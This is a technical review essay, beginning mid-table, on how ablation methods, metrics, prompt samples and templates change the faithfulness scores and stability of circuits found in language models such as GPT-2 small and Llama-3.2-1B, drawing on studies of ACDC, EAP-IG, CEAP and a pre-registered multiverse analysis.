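| Direction | Which run to alter | Damage a clean run; restore clean signals in a corrupted run |
| Set | Which parts to alter | The circuit; everything outside it |

These options give 384 combinations, although some make no sense, such as restoring a clean signal with zeros. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, including those behind ACDC and the IOI, Greater-Than and docstring circuits, and found that no two had used the same combination.

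The direction of patching and the set of components patched affect what the test can detect. If a researcher restores clean signals inside the circuit during a corrupted run, those signals can also travel along edges outside the circuit, so a circuit with missing edges may still pass. Corrupting everything outside the circuit during a clean run blocks those routes.

### Re-scoring the IOI circuit

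The researchers who found the IOI circuit by hand reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference, a ratio calculated without subtracting a baseline. They described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. Each head in the circuit therefore kept all its incoming connections, including those the circuit leaves out, so they were in effect testing a larger circuit.

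When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges instead, the score rose from 87% to around 150%, meaning the isolated circuit separated the two names far more strongly than the full model does. Edge ablation best matches the original hypothesis, but it gives a worse fit to the model.

Replacing the mean with signals from individual prompts lowered the score, although the drop was statistically significant only for head ablations. Ablating at every token position, rather than only those the circuit specifies, also lowered it. The circuit scored consistently higher on prompts where the repeated name comes first in the opening pair ("Mary and John ... Mary gave a drink to") than on those where it comes second ("John and Mary ... Mary gave a drink to"). The original study had pooled the two orders.

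The score also rose steadily as the mean included more prompts, and a mean over only about four reproduced the published 87%. A mean over so few prompts probably still favours particular names, which would push the model towards particular wrong answers.

Even the order of the arithmetic changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they divided first.

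Dividing first also shows how much the circuit's performance varies from prompt to prompt. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name and the denominator is close to zero. But scores for the middle half of the prompts were widely spread too, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied this variation by looking for the inputs on which the IOI, Greater-Than and docstring circuits diverge most from the full model.

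The most extreme change Miller and colleagues found was in a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resample ablation, its accuracy was 0%. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the model scored about that when they mean-ablated the whole model. The circuit did worse than guessing because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from another sport, so the replacement signals support a wrong answer. The circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where recall happens, not to find a complete circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute them, but it does show that replacing signals can add information as well as remove it.

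### The best circuit depends on the test

The choice of ablation method matters more in automated discovery, because the algorithm uses ablation to decide which edges to keep, as well as to score the final circuit. Miller and colleagues examined this effect by returning to two tracr models whose mechanisms are known. ACDC had done badly on both when it ablated with corrupted values and perfectly when it used zeros.

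One of these models reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". The only useful information one of its edges carries is the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in the signal from another prompt changes nothing, and a search that uses resampling can drop the edge. Replacing the signal with zeros destroys the position information, so a search that uses zeros has to keep the edge. ACDC's developers had treated the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer and scored the resampling runs against them.

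Miller and colleagues rescored the results, using the edges needed under resampling as the reference circuit. ACDC then recovered both circuits perfectly, as did the two older methods once they were also applied to edges. The earlier scores were low because the search used resampling while the reference circuit had been defined with zeros. A developer who chose zeros because of their perfect scores would have learned only that the reference circuit had been defined the same way.

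Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself have an optimal circuit. They write, "The ablation partly determines the task." For IOI, zero ablation deletes the information that a name is due next, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. Mean ablation over IOI-style prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only needs the components that select which name. If they are right, two researchers who get different circuits because they used different ablations have answered different questions, and neither has made a mistake.

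### How much of the disagreement does this explain?

The argument is convincing for information that never varies across the prompts. In a blog post on circuit metrics, Niels and Iván make the same point with a group of components whose combined output is constant and not zero. A circuit that omits this group will probably score very badly under zero ablation and very well under resampling. But naming the ablation isn't enough to specify the question, because a mean over ordinary web text would delete the information that a name should come next, while a mean over IOI prompts would keep it.

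The idea that different ablation methods answer different questions explains much less of the IOI re-scoring, because some of the differences in method are errors. An average over four prompts is a poor estimate of the larger average that researchers want, and the remedy is to use more prompts. The choice between ablating heads and edges should also follow from the circuit. Miller and colleagues themselves hold that researchers should test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and should ablate at specific positions if the circuit specifies them. Researchers choose which question to ask mostly through the replacement value and the prompts it comes from.

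Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, think that even the replacement value has a right answer. They ask how well the model could have done on a task without a given component. Replacing the component's output can do damage in two ways. *Deletion* removes information the model was using. *Spoofing* inserts false information, as with the athlete from another sport, or leaves later components with a combination of signals they never met in training. Only deletion tells us how important the component was. They therefore replace the output of component A with the constant that does the least damage:

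$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here M(x) is the full model's prediction on prompt x, M_A(x, a) is its prediction with A's output fixed at a, and L measures the gap between them. No zero, mean or randomly drawn signal can do less damage than this constant, because a replacement chosen without looking at x is at best one of the candidates for a. Any extra damage from another method must be spoofing. For the median component in GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this account, most of what the usual methods measure as importance is an artefact of the replacement.

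This is a strong reason to distrust zero ablation, but researchers still have to choose which question to ask. The optimal constant depends on the prompts used to fit it. If it is fitted to IOI prompts, it can keep the information that a name is due, so the ablation tests only the narrower task. Researchers also choose the loss L. Li and Janson's method does remove one decision that they call subjective, designing a corrupted prompt for each new task.

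### One circuit, three scores

The choice of ablation can also change which circuit looks best. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored four IOI circuits under three ablations. A score of 1 means that the circuit's average logit difference equals the full model's:

| Circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
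| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning, an algorithm that learns which edges to cut by gradient descent, produces the circuits that score furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to 1 under resampling. The hand-found circuit goes from second closest under mean ablation to furthest under resampling. The comparison between rows isn't quite fair, since the circuits differ enormously in size and Zhang and colleagues had selected the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits for scoring at least 0.85 under resampling. Within a row, however, only the ablation changes, and the hand-found circuit could be described as reproducing 96% or 64% of the behaviour, depending on which ablation is used.

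In their paper on *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) credit Miller and colleagues with showing that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Miller and colleagues don't report such a reversal, though the table above contains one. Seth and colleagues point out that each research group's code has its own ablation built in, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. A user who downloads the code therefore adopts someone else's choice of ablation, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

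Researchers have not converged on an ablation method since 2024. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness with mean ablation, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resampling to test whether a circuit is sufficient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value, and repeats its main experiments with means. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions, and reports how the results depend on the method as part of its findings.

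The choice of ablation can also determine how small a circuit looks. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that more components were needed to maintain good performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation after trying part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces signals with others that the researcher's explanation treats as equivalent, and finding it much harder to satisfy. The paper also argues that mean ablation gives more complete circuits than activation patching does. Its openness is welcome, but adopting a test after a harder one has gone badly is an example of Gelman and Loken's forking paths, and one of the few places where the choice of ablation could introduce directional bias instead of arbitrary variation.

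Some conclusions hold when the ablation method changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the backup heads that take over in GPT-2 small when the main IOI heads stop working. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time gave an AUC between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on whether the replacement was zeros, a mean, a resampled signal or noise. The paper's own method, which accounts for what else has been ablated, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four. Much of the sensitivity to the choice of replacement in this case came from the weakness of ranking heads one at a time.

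### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

A score that shifts with the ablation might still be useful if it put circuits in the right order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing circuits of exactly the same size. They gave each circuit two scores. One was faithfulness F, based on KL divergence, on 100 validation prompts. The other was held-out behaviour Q, the share of answers on 100 new prompts that matched the full model's, mistakes included. (For Greater-Than, Q instead counts answers that are later than the start year.) A pair is *misranked* when the better circuit B and the worse circuit W satisfy

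$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The first test used no discovery algorithm. It started from a reference circuit and replaced anywhere from one component to three quarters of them with the same number from outside the circuit. Because no algorithm had searched for these edited circuits, any misranking among them comes from the scoring. On Greater-Than, F ranked the worse of two edited circuits higher in 4.4% of pairs under resampling, 6.2% under mean ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

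Zero ablation wasn't always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared edited IOI circuits with the reference circuit, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs, while zero ablation misranked only 3.9%.

They then ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four language-model tasks (IOI, Greater-Than, docstring and forming acronyms) and compared circuits that the same method had found for the same task. Edge-SP, the one method not described so far, learns a mask over the edges. These are the misranking rates:

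| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Switching to another measure didn't help much. Across the four methods under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. A better search algorithm wouldn't solve this either, because the better circuit was already among the results and a researcher who trusted F would have discarded it.

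However, the losses under resampling were usually small. The median gap in Q was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. Each circuit answered the 100 test prompts three times, with replacement signals from a different prompt each time. For tasks with one answer per prompt, a gap of 0.67 points is therefore two answers out of 300, which another set of test prompts could easily reverse. Some of these misrankings are probably due to noise in Q rather than a fault in F.

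### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *context distortion*. The circuit's components still run during the test, but the ablation replaces some of their inputs. For example, a head that copies the right name might use a steady signal from an MLP outside the circuit to set how strongly it copies. Replacing that signal changes the head's behaviour, even though the circuit itself is unchanged. A rival circuit that follows the model less well may then score higher because it depends less on components outside it. Resampling doesn't prevent this, because a signal that is normal in the prompt it came from can make no sense in another.

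To test the explanation, they selected 100 pairs that differed in Q by at least half a point and were misranked on both the validation and the test prompts. They restored some of the full model's signals at connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. For each pair they tried ten sets of connections at each of five sizes, from about 80% of the eligible groups down to 5%. They counted a success on the validation prompts only if the same set also corrected the ranking on the test prompts.

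At least one set worked in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 in which the original ablation was resampling. In 60 cases, a set of the smallest size worked, typically by restoring 17 connections into a single component. A few inputs can therefore determine which circuit looks more faithful.

The 96 is hard to interpret because each case had up to 50 attempts, and restoring most of the missing signals brings both circuits closer to the full model. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. It would also help to know how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking. If it could do so nearly as often, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile, but not that the restored signals had been the specific cause of the error. The restored signals might also give a circuit information that it couldn't have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues present restoration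 as a diagnostic, not as a better score.

### Behaviour also needs an ablation

Geng and colleagues measured Q under resampling, so it isn't an independent standard for comparing ablations. They had to use some ablation, because a circuit can't run without values for the inputs it leaves out. On Greater-Than, resampling uses signals from other prompts of the same kind, which preserve the information that a two-digit number comes next, while zeros may not. If the ablation defines the task, the jump from 4.4% to 53.4% compares performance on two tasks, and unrelated rankings would produce a rate of roughly one half. If they had measured Q with zeros, resampling might have looked unreliable instead.

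The resampling results are better evidence of a fault in faithfulness, because F and Q use the same kind of ablation in them. The losses in these results are also small.

Matching the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit uses the model's mechanism either, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. They also studied ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark whose builders specified each model's mechanism in advance. Q usually fell sharply as they replaced more of the known circuit. But in one of the ten models, circuits with three quarters of their edges replaced still agreed with the model on about 90% of answers, compared with 97% for the true circuit.

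Checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors is a more demanding test, since a circuit can get easy prompts right in many ways. Overall agreement barely tests this on IOI, because GPT-2 small made only 225 errors on a set of 26,000 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, or about one per 100. They therefore scored right and wrong answers separately. Under mean ablation, the manually found IOI circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right answers and 15.2% of its errors. Resampling raised the match on errors to 40.6% but lowered the match on right answers to 91.2%, so this test also depends on the ablation method.

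Zhang and colleagues then kept mean ablation fixed and searched for components missing from the circuit. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position raised the circuit's match with the model's errors on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered its match on the right answers by less than half a point. Without these additions, the circuit had scored 0.956 for faithfulness.

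## Rerunning one pipeline on new prompts and settings

A researcher who has chosen an algorithm, an ablation and a metric still has to choose the prompts. A second researcher who uses the same method with a different hundred sentences about Mary and John should get the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) tested how often that happens. They treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that depends partly on which prompts were used, just as a poll result depends partly on who was polled.

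### An edge's importance is an average

Patching measures an edge's importance on one prompt at a time. In simplified notation, the importance of edge e on a clean prompt x, whose corrupted partner is x′, is

$$S_e(x) = m\big(M(x)\big) - m\big(M_{e \leftarrow x'}(x)\big)$$

where m is the metric, M(x) is the model's normal output, and the second term uses the output when edge e carries the value it had on x′. The researcher wants to know how much the edge matters across the whole population D of prompts that count as the task:

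$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[S_e(x)]$$

Nobody can run every such prompt, so the researcher averages S over N of them and gets an estimate, $\hat\mu_e$. A selection step then turns the estimates into a circuit C:

$$e \in C \iff |\hat\mu_e| \ge \tau$$

Keeping the n highest-scoring edges works the same way, with τ set at the nth-highest score. A small error in the data causes only a small error in the scores, but selection either keeps or drops each edge, so that error can add or remove one.

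Here are invented scores for seven edges, estimated from two samples of prompts, with τ at 0.050:

| Edge | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | In circuit 1? | In circuit 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.210 | 0.204 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.094 | 0.101 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.053 | 0.048 | Yes | No |
| D | 0.051 | 0.047 | Yes | No |
| E | 0.049 | 0.052 | No | Yes |
| F | 0.046 | 0.051 | No | Yes |
| G | 0.012 | 0.015 | No | No |

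No score moves by more than 0.007 between the two samples, and the two columns of scores correlate above 0.99. Yet the circuits share only two of the six edges that appear in either one, a Jaccard index of 0.33. If τ had been 0.030 or 0.070, the two samples would have produced identical circuits, because no edge scores close to either value. A model with tens of thousands of edges may have no threshold that is so far from every score.

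Errors in the scoring method also do their damage near the cut-off. Zhang and Wang ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small on IOI and kept the top 20. Actual patching ranked one head, known for detecting repeated tokens, 7th. The gradient estimate ranked it 27th, outside the circuit, and their correction moved it up to 12th. The correction barely changed the overall ranking, and most of the benefit came near the cut-off.

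Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. For EAP, the fast gradient estimate, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* concludes that a component's causal effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property".

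That is true of the effect on a single prompt, but the population mean μ is fixed, and averaging over more prompts brings the estimate closer to it. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. If it is 1.2 times the mean, the standard error is 12%, and a researcher would need nearly 600 prompts to reach 5%. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, found that circuits became steadily more stable as the dataset grew. Adding prompts is therefore a partial remedy, although edges almost exactly on the cut-off will keep flipping in and out of the circuit however many are added.

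### New data, same method

Méloux and colleagues ran their main experiments with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose a verb that fits "The worker" or "The workers". To build each circuit, they started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more until a path connected the input to the output. If 2,000 edges weren't enough, they recorded a failure.

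They changed the data by bootstrap resampling, generating entirely new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts. *Bootstrap resampling* draws prompts at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the old one. Some prompts then appear more than once and others not at all. They made 100 such sets. Besides the Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, they measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

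| | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard index | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Mean circuit error | 0.440 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Jaccard, IOI and Greater-Than only | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Error, IOI and Greater-Than only | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The last two rows, averaged from the detailed results, make the comparison fairer, because the paraphrase test left out subject-verb agreement.

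The bootstrap unexpectedly did worst. Statisticians use it to imitate drawing new data of the same size, so the first two columns should be close. Some of the gap probably comes from differences between the datasets. On IOI, circuits in Llama-3.2-1B gave the wrong answer on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test and 15% with new datasets. Chance in resampling is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The original prompts came from Hanna and colleagues' collection and the new ones apparently came from a generator, so the two sets may have differed in size or variety. The 0.561 is therefore good evidence that these circuits were unstable on these prompts, but weaker evidence that resampling disturbs a circuit more than rewording does.

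Stability also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For IOI under the bootstrap, the mean Jaccard index was 0.67 in GPT-2 small, 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 in its instruction-trained version. Much of what researchers know about circuits comes from GPT-2 small, the most stable of the three models here. Its Jaccard scores also fell into several clusters, which suggests that the search kept finding one of a few distinct circuits. This may be a sign of non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well.

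Even the low figures are far above chance. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges at this level of detail, so two random 30-edge circuits would almost never share one. The Jaccard index can exaggerate disagreement when one circuit is contained in another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which is about training that concentrates a behaviour in a smaller circuit, reports both the Jaccard index and *containment*, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that the larger one includes. For IOI circuits found with different random seeds, the median Jaccard index was 0.53 and the median containment was 0.93, so the circuits differed mostly in how many edges they included.

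### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and varied the version of EAP, the way of combining an edge's scores (a sum or a median), and the value that replaces a removed edge. For each task, they found the median circuit, the most typical one in the set, and measured how much every other circuit overlapped with it. In the instruction-trained Llama model, the lowest overlap on Greater-Than was 0.086, when they combined scores with a median. The lowest on IOI was 0.071, when they computed gradients only at the clean and corrupted inputs.

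Those two numbers are less damning than they look, because the circuits are so small. The median IOI circuit has six edges, and the seven settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges. The index of 0.071 comes from a nine-edge circuit that shares one edge with the median circuit, out of 14 distinct edges between them. The smallest circuit has three edges, two of them in the median circuit, for an index of 2/7, or 0.286. For a circuit that size, the nearest other possible values are 0.125, with one shared edge, and 0.5, with three. The index is a little less coarse for Greater-Than, where the 0.086 comes from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36.

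These IOI circuits are also poor explanations. Each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Five of the seven had the same error and KL divergence, to the precision reported, despite having different edges. That suggests the edges in the circuit hardly affected the output, and that the answers came mostly from the signals patched in around them. A search that stops as soon as a path connects input to output can easily stop too early. Researchers are unlikely to publish circuits that disagree with the model this often, so we can learn little from the instability of these circuits about the ones that people do publish.

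GPT-2 small is a better test, because its circuits had much lower errors. On Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues varied the resampling, the scoring method, the replacement value and the pruning all at once and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges ever appeared in one. By comparison, 330 random circuits of just 20 edges each would have included about 6,000 different edges, so the runs were consistent in excluding almost the entire model. Which edges they included varied much more, with 94 appearing in at least 30% of the circuits and only a handful in more than 80%. Someone who ran the pipeline once couldn't tell those few edges from the rest.

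### How much to corrupt the input

A corrupted prompt is usually another sentence, but a researcher can also corrupt an input by adding noise to the token embeddings, and must then choose how much to add. Méloux and colleagues tried nine noise amplitudes between 0.01 and 5 in GPT-2 small. As the amplitude rose, the circuits generally became less faithful and overlapped less. Above 0.5 they became more stable again, but performed badly.

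High stability therefore doesn't guarantee a good circuit. Noise strong enough to ruin the computation may ruin it in the same way every time, so that a search keeps returning the same useless edges. Relative variation peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2, where the circuits still made few errors, so Méloux and colleagues suggest 0.2 as a starting point for stress tests of GPT-2 small. That is sensible for a stress test, but a researcher who only wanted to find a circuit would have no principled reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.05, and the two amplitudes could produce different circuits.

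### A score with less noise

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) investigate why EAP-IG is unstable. They attribute part of the instability to the method's formula.

EAP-IG multiplies the signal's total movement by the average gradient over K steps from the corrupted input to the clean one, so every step gets equal weight, even if the signal hardly moved during some of them. Wu and colleagues' method, *conductance-based EAP* (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the distance the signal actually travelled in that step. If $a^k$ is the signal at step k, treated as a single number, and $g^k$ is the gradient there, the score is

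$$\text{CEAP}(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

An example adapted from their proof shows the difference. Over three steps, edge 1's signal moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1, so its largest move has no effect on the output. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 1.11. CEAP multiplies each movement by its own gradient and adds the results, 1/3, 0 and 1/3, to get 0.67, which is the change that real patching would produce. Edge 2's signal moves by 1 in every step, with a constant gradient of 1/3, so both methods correctly give it a score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks edge 1 first, although edge 2 has the larger effect.

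Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always gets this ranking right when the output is a sum of separate branches. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers process it in ways that are not additive. If two edges back each other up in an OR gate, CEAP would give each a score of about 0.5, even though patching either one alone would change nothing. The proof gives CEAP a firmer basis than EAP-IG, but CEAP's scores are still not exact.

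To test stability, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each, and compared all six pairs. They did this on the same three tasks for four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, across a range of circuit sizes. CEAP's circuits were also about as faithful, so the overlap didn't come from picking the same irrelevant edges every time. But they weren't consistently more faithful, so a researcher comparing the two methods on faithfulness alone could have missed the improvement in stability.

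This part of the instability is arbitrary variation, which better engineering can reduce. Researchers can prefer CEAP to EAP-IG, or add more prompts, without deciding anything about the task.

### Different sentences, different circuits

Wu and colleagues found a second source of instability that a better score doesn't remove. They identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, which were written from many sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The model also used different circuits for different templates on IOI and Greater-Than, as did a second small model.

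Wu and colleagues compared circuits for two prompts that a person would say belong to the same task. The circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, and the one found on "The teachers the parent" had 754. Their Jaccard index was 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. When the researchers ran that prompt through the first prompt's circuit, the wrong form got 22 points more than the right one.

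Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant stayed faithful on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the object in a particular box. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a circuit found on questions about the first object listed scored 0.93 for faithfulness on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

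A researcher who mixes templates may not notice the problem. Rai and colleagues pooled addition problems and box questions in equal parts and searched for a single circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as that of circuits found on each task separately. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, so the pooled circuit had evidently combined two mechanisms, which its own faithfulness scores did not reveal. The same thing can happen within one task, because the usual algorithms average each edge's scores over all the prompts before selecting edges.

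Averaging may also explain why paraphrasing appeared to have little effect in Méloux and colleagues' results. If every dataset contains a similar mix of phrasings, the average circuit will be similar too, even when each phrasing has its own circuit. They also did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found two groups of circuits with almost no overlap.

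Wu and colleagues also tried transformers that OpenAI researchers had trained with most of their weights at zero, which makes circuits smaller. These models still used different circuits for different templates. As the number of nonzero weights fell, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may only mean that the models used a smaller set of parts for more purposes.

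Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach because the task can appear in countless templates. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible, which is stronger than the evidence supports, because countless templates don't imply countless circuits. GPT-2 small had two broad groups for about thirty agreement templates, and in Rai and colleagues' tests no pair of addition or sequence-completion variants failed in both directions. Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts by their edge scores, then finding one circuit for each group. The model's behaviour then partly determines what counts as one task, although a person still supplies the prompts and the sorting method.

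The template problem clearly shows automation moving judgement to another step. Researchers working by hand chose which sentences to study and which heads to test. EAP-IG and CEAP automate the choice of heads, so the choice of sentences now determines much of the result. The likelier danger is a preference shared by the whole field, since everyone who downloads the same IOI generator will agree about the circuit for those sentences. There is no evidence that anyone picks templates to get a favoured circuit.

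### How stable is stable enough?

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who report a circuit also report how it varies under bootstrap resampling and justify their settings. They also tentatively suggest that a circuit's mean bootstrap Jaccard index should be above 0.8.

Reporting the number takes little effort and would have exposed many of the problems above. The cut-off is harder to defend, because the share of edges that two circuits must have in common depends on their size. Two circuits of 100 edges pass if they share 89, but two circuits of six edges must be identical, since sharing five gives only 5/7, or 0.71. In Méloux and colleagues' own bootstrap results, only one of eight combinations of model and task passes. It is GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, which scores 1.00 with a circuit of a single edge. For the same task, another version of EAP-IG found a circuit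 of 21 edges that has a slightly lower error and doesn't include that edge.

Larger circuits made of larger parts meet the rule easily. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on whole heads and MLPs instead of edges, kept 70% of them, and repeated the search on three samples of data. Across six models and two tasks, the mean Jaccard index was between 0.80 and 0.92. For Llama-3.2-1B it was 0.83 on IOI and 0.80 on Greater-Than, while Méloux and colleagues' edge circuits in the same model scored 0.39 and 0.42. But two random selections of 70% of a model's parts would have an index of about 0.54. A researcher could therefore meet the rule by reporting a bigger circuit.

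The rule also has the problem it is meant to detect, because it turns a continuous score into a yes or a no. Three of the seven combinations that fail scored 0.66, 0.67 and 0.69. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.65 would make half of the eight count as stable, and no statistical theory favours 0.8 over 0.65.

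## A pre-registered test of 15,840 analysis settings

Méloux and colleagues varied at most four kinds of choice at once. In August 2026, Ajay Pravin Mahale published a much larger multiverse analysis that varied seven kinds of choice across 15,840 specifications, all using GPT-2 small and the IOI task.

Most studies compare circuits edge by edge, but two circuits could differ in many edges and still support the same statement about the model, such as "this behaviour depends on the late layers". A reader outside the field will usually see only such a statement, so Mahale turned each circuit into one and counted how often the statements disagreed.

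The test was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Mahale regards circuits as an obvious source of evidence about how a system reaches its decisions. The question was whether two competent analysts using the same system and tool, but different defensible settings, would file the same statement.

### From settings to a statement

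The grid's seven axes include the discovery objective (what the search tries to optimise), the metric, the ablation and the random seed, which took five values. Every option came from a published implementation, so Mahale could not invent odd settings to widen the spread. Mahale used *auto-circuit*, a software library for circuit discovery (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), and committed the analysis plan to a public repository with a timestamp before the main run.

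A threshold rule, also fixed in advance, gave each circuit one of ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 edges. A program then converted each circuit into a structured statement that includes a *layer band* (roughly where in the model the circuit sits) and a *size class*.

Mahale's method rules out using a language model for this step because it might describe the same circuit in two different ways, making it impossible to tell whether a disagreement came from the analysis or the writing. A deterministic program always gives the same circuit the same statement, so any disagreement must come from a difference between the circuits.

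A few months earlier, *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) had studied the same model and task with a single specification. Mahale patched attention heads on 50 prompts from two templates and kept the six heads with the largest effects. All six were in layers 7 to 10 of a model with layers 0 to 11. A language model then wrote explanations, which scored 99% for quality, compared with 60% for sentences from fixed templates.

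That score mostly measured how detailed an explanation was. Two of its five criteria gave credit for citing attention percentages and for naming the second person in the prompt, and the template sentences did neither. The circuit was also weaker than the explanations of it suggested. It scored 36.0% on the paper's combined measure of faithfulness, compared with 35.6% for six heads picked at random.

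### How often the statements disagree

The *flip rate*, F, is the chance that two randomly chosen specifications give different statements. If N specifications produce a statement and n_c of them give statement c, then

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Suppose ten specifications split 5, 3 and 2 among three statements. They form 45 pairs, of which 14 agree: 10 in the group of five, 3 in the group of three and 1 in the group of two. The other 31 pairs disagree, so F is 31/45, or 0.69. If all ten specifications had agreed, F would have been 0.

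In the actual study, 7,561 of the 15,840 specifications produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs disagreed (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%). The most common statement came from 41.1% of these specifications. Of the two most common statements, one attributes IOI to the early layers and the other to the late layers. Someone who ran only one specification and found late layers would not have known that other reasonable settings pointed to early ones.

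The metric mattered more than any of the other six axes. If every analyst had to use the same metric, the flip rate would fall by less than a fifth, to 59.4%, and standardising any other axis would help less. Circuit discovery on IOI has no single setting that dominates the way the learning rate did in the dispute over optimizers.

The random seed hardly affected the results. A researcher who checked a result by rerunning the same settings with new seeds would find it stable and miss most of the disagreement between settings.

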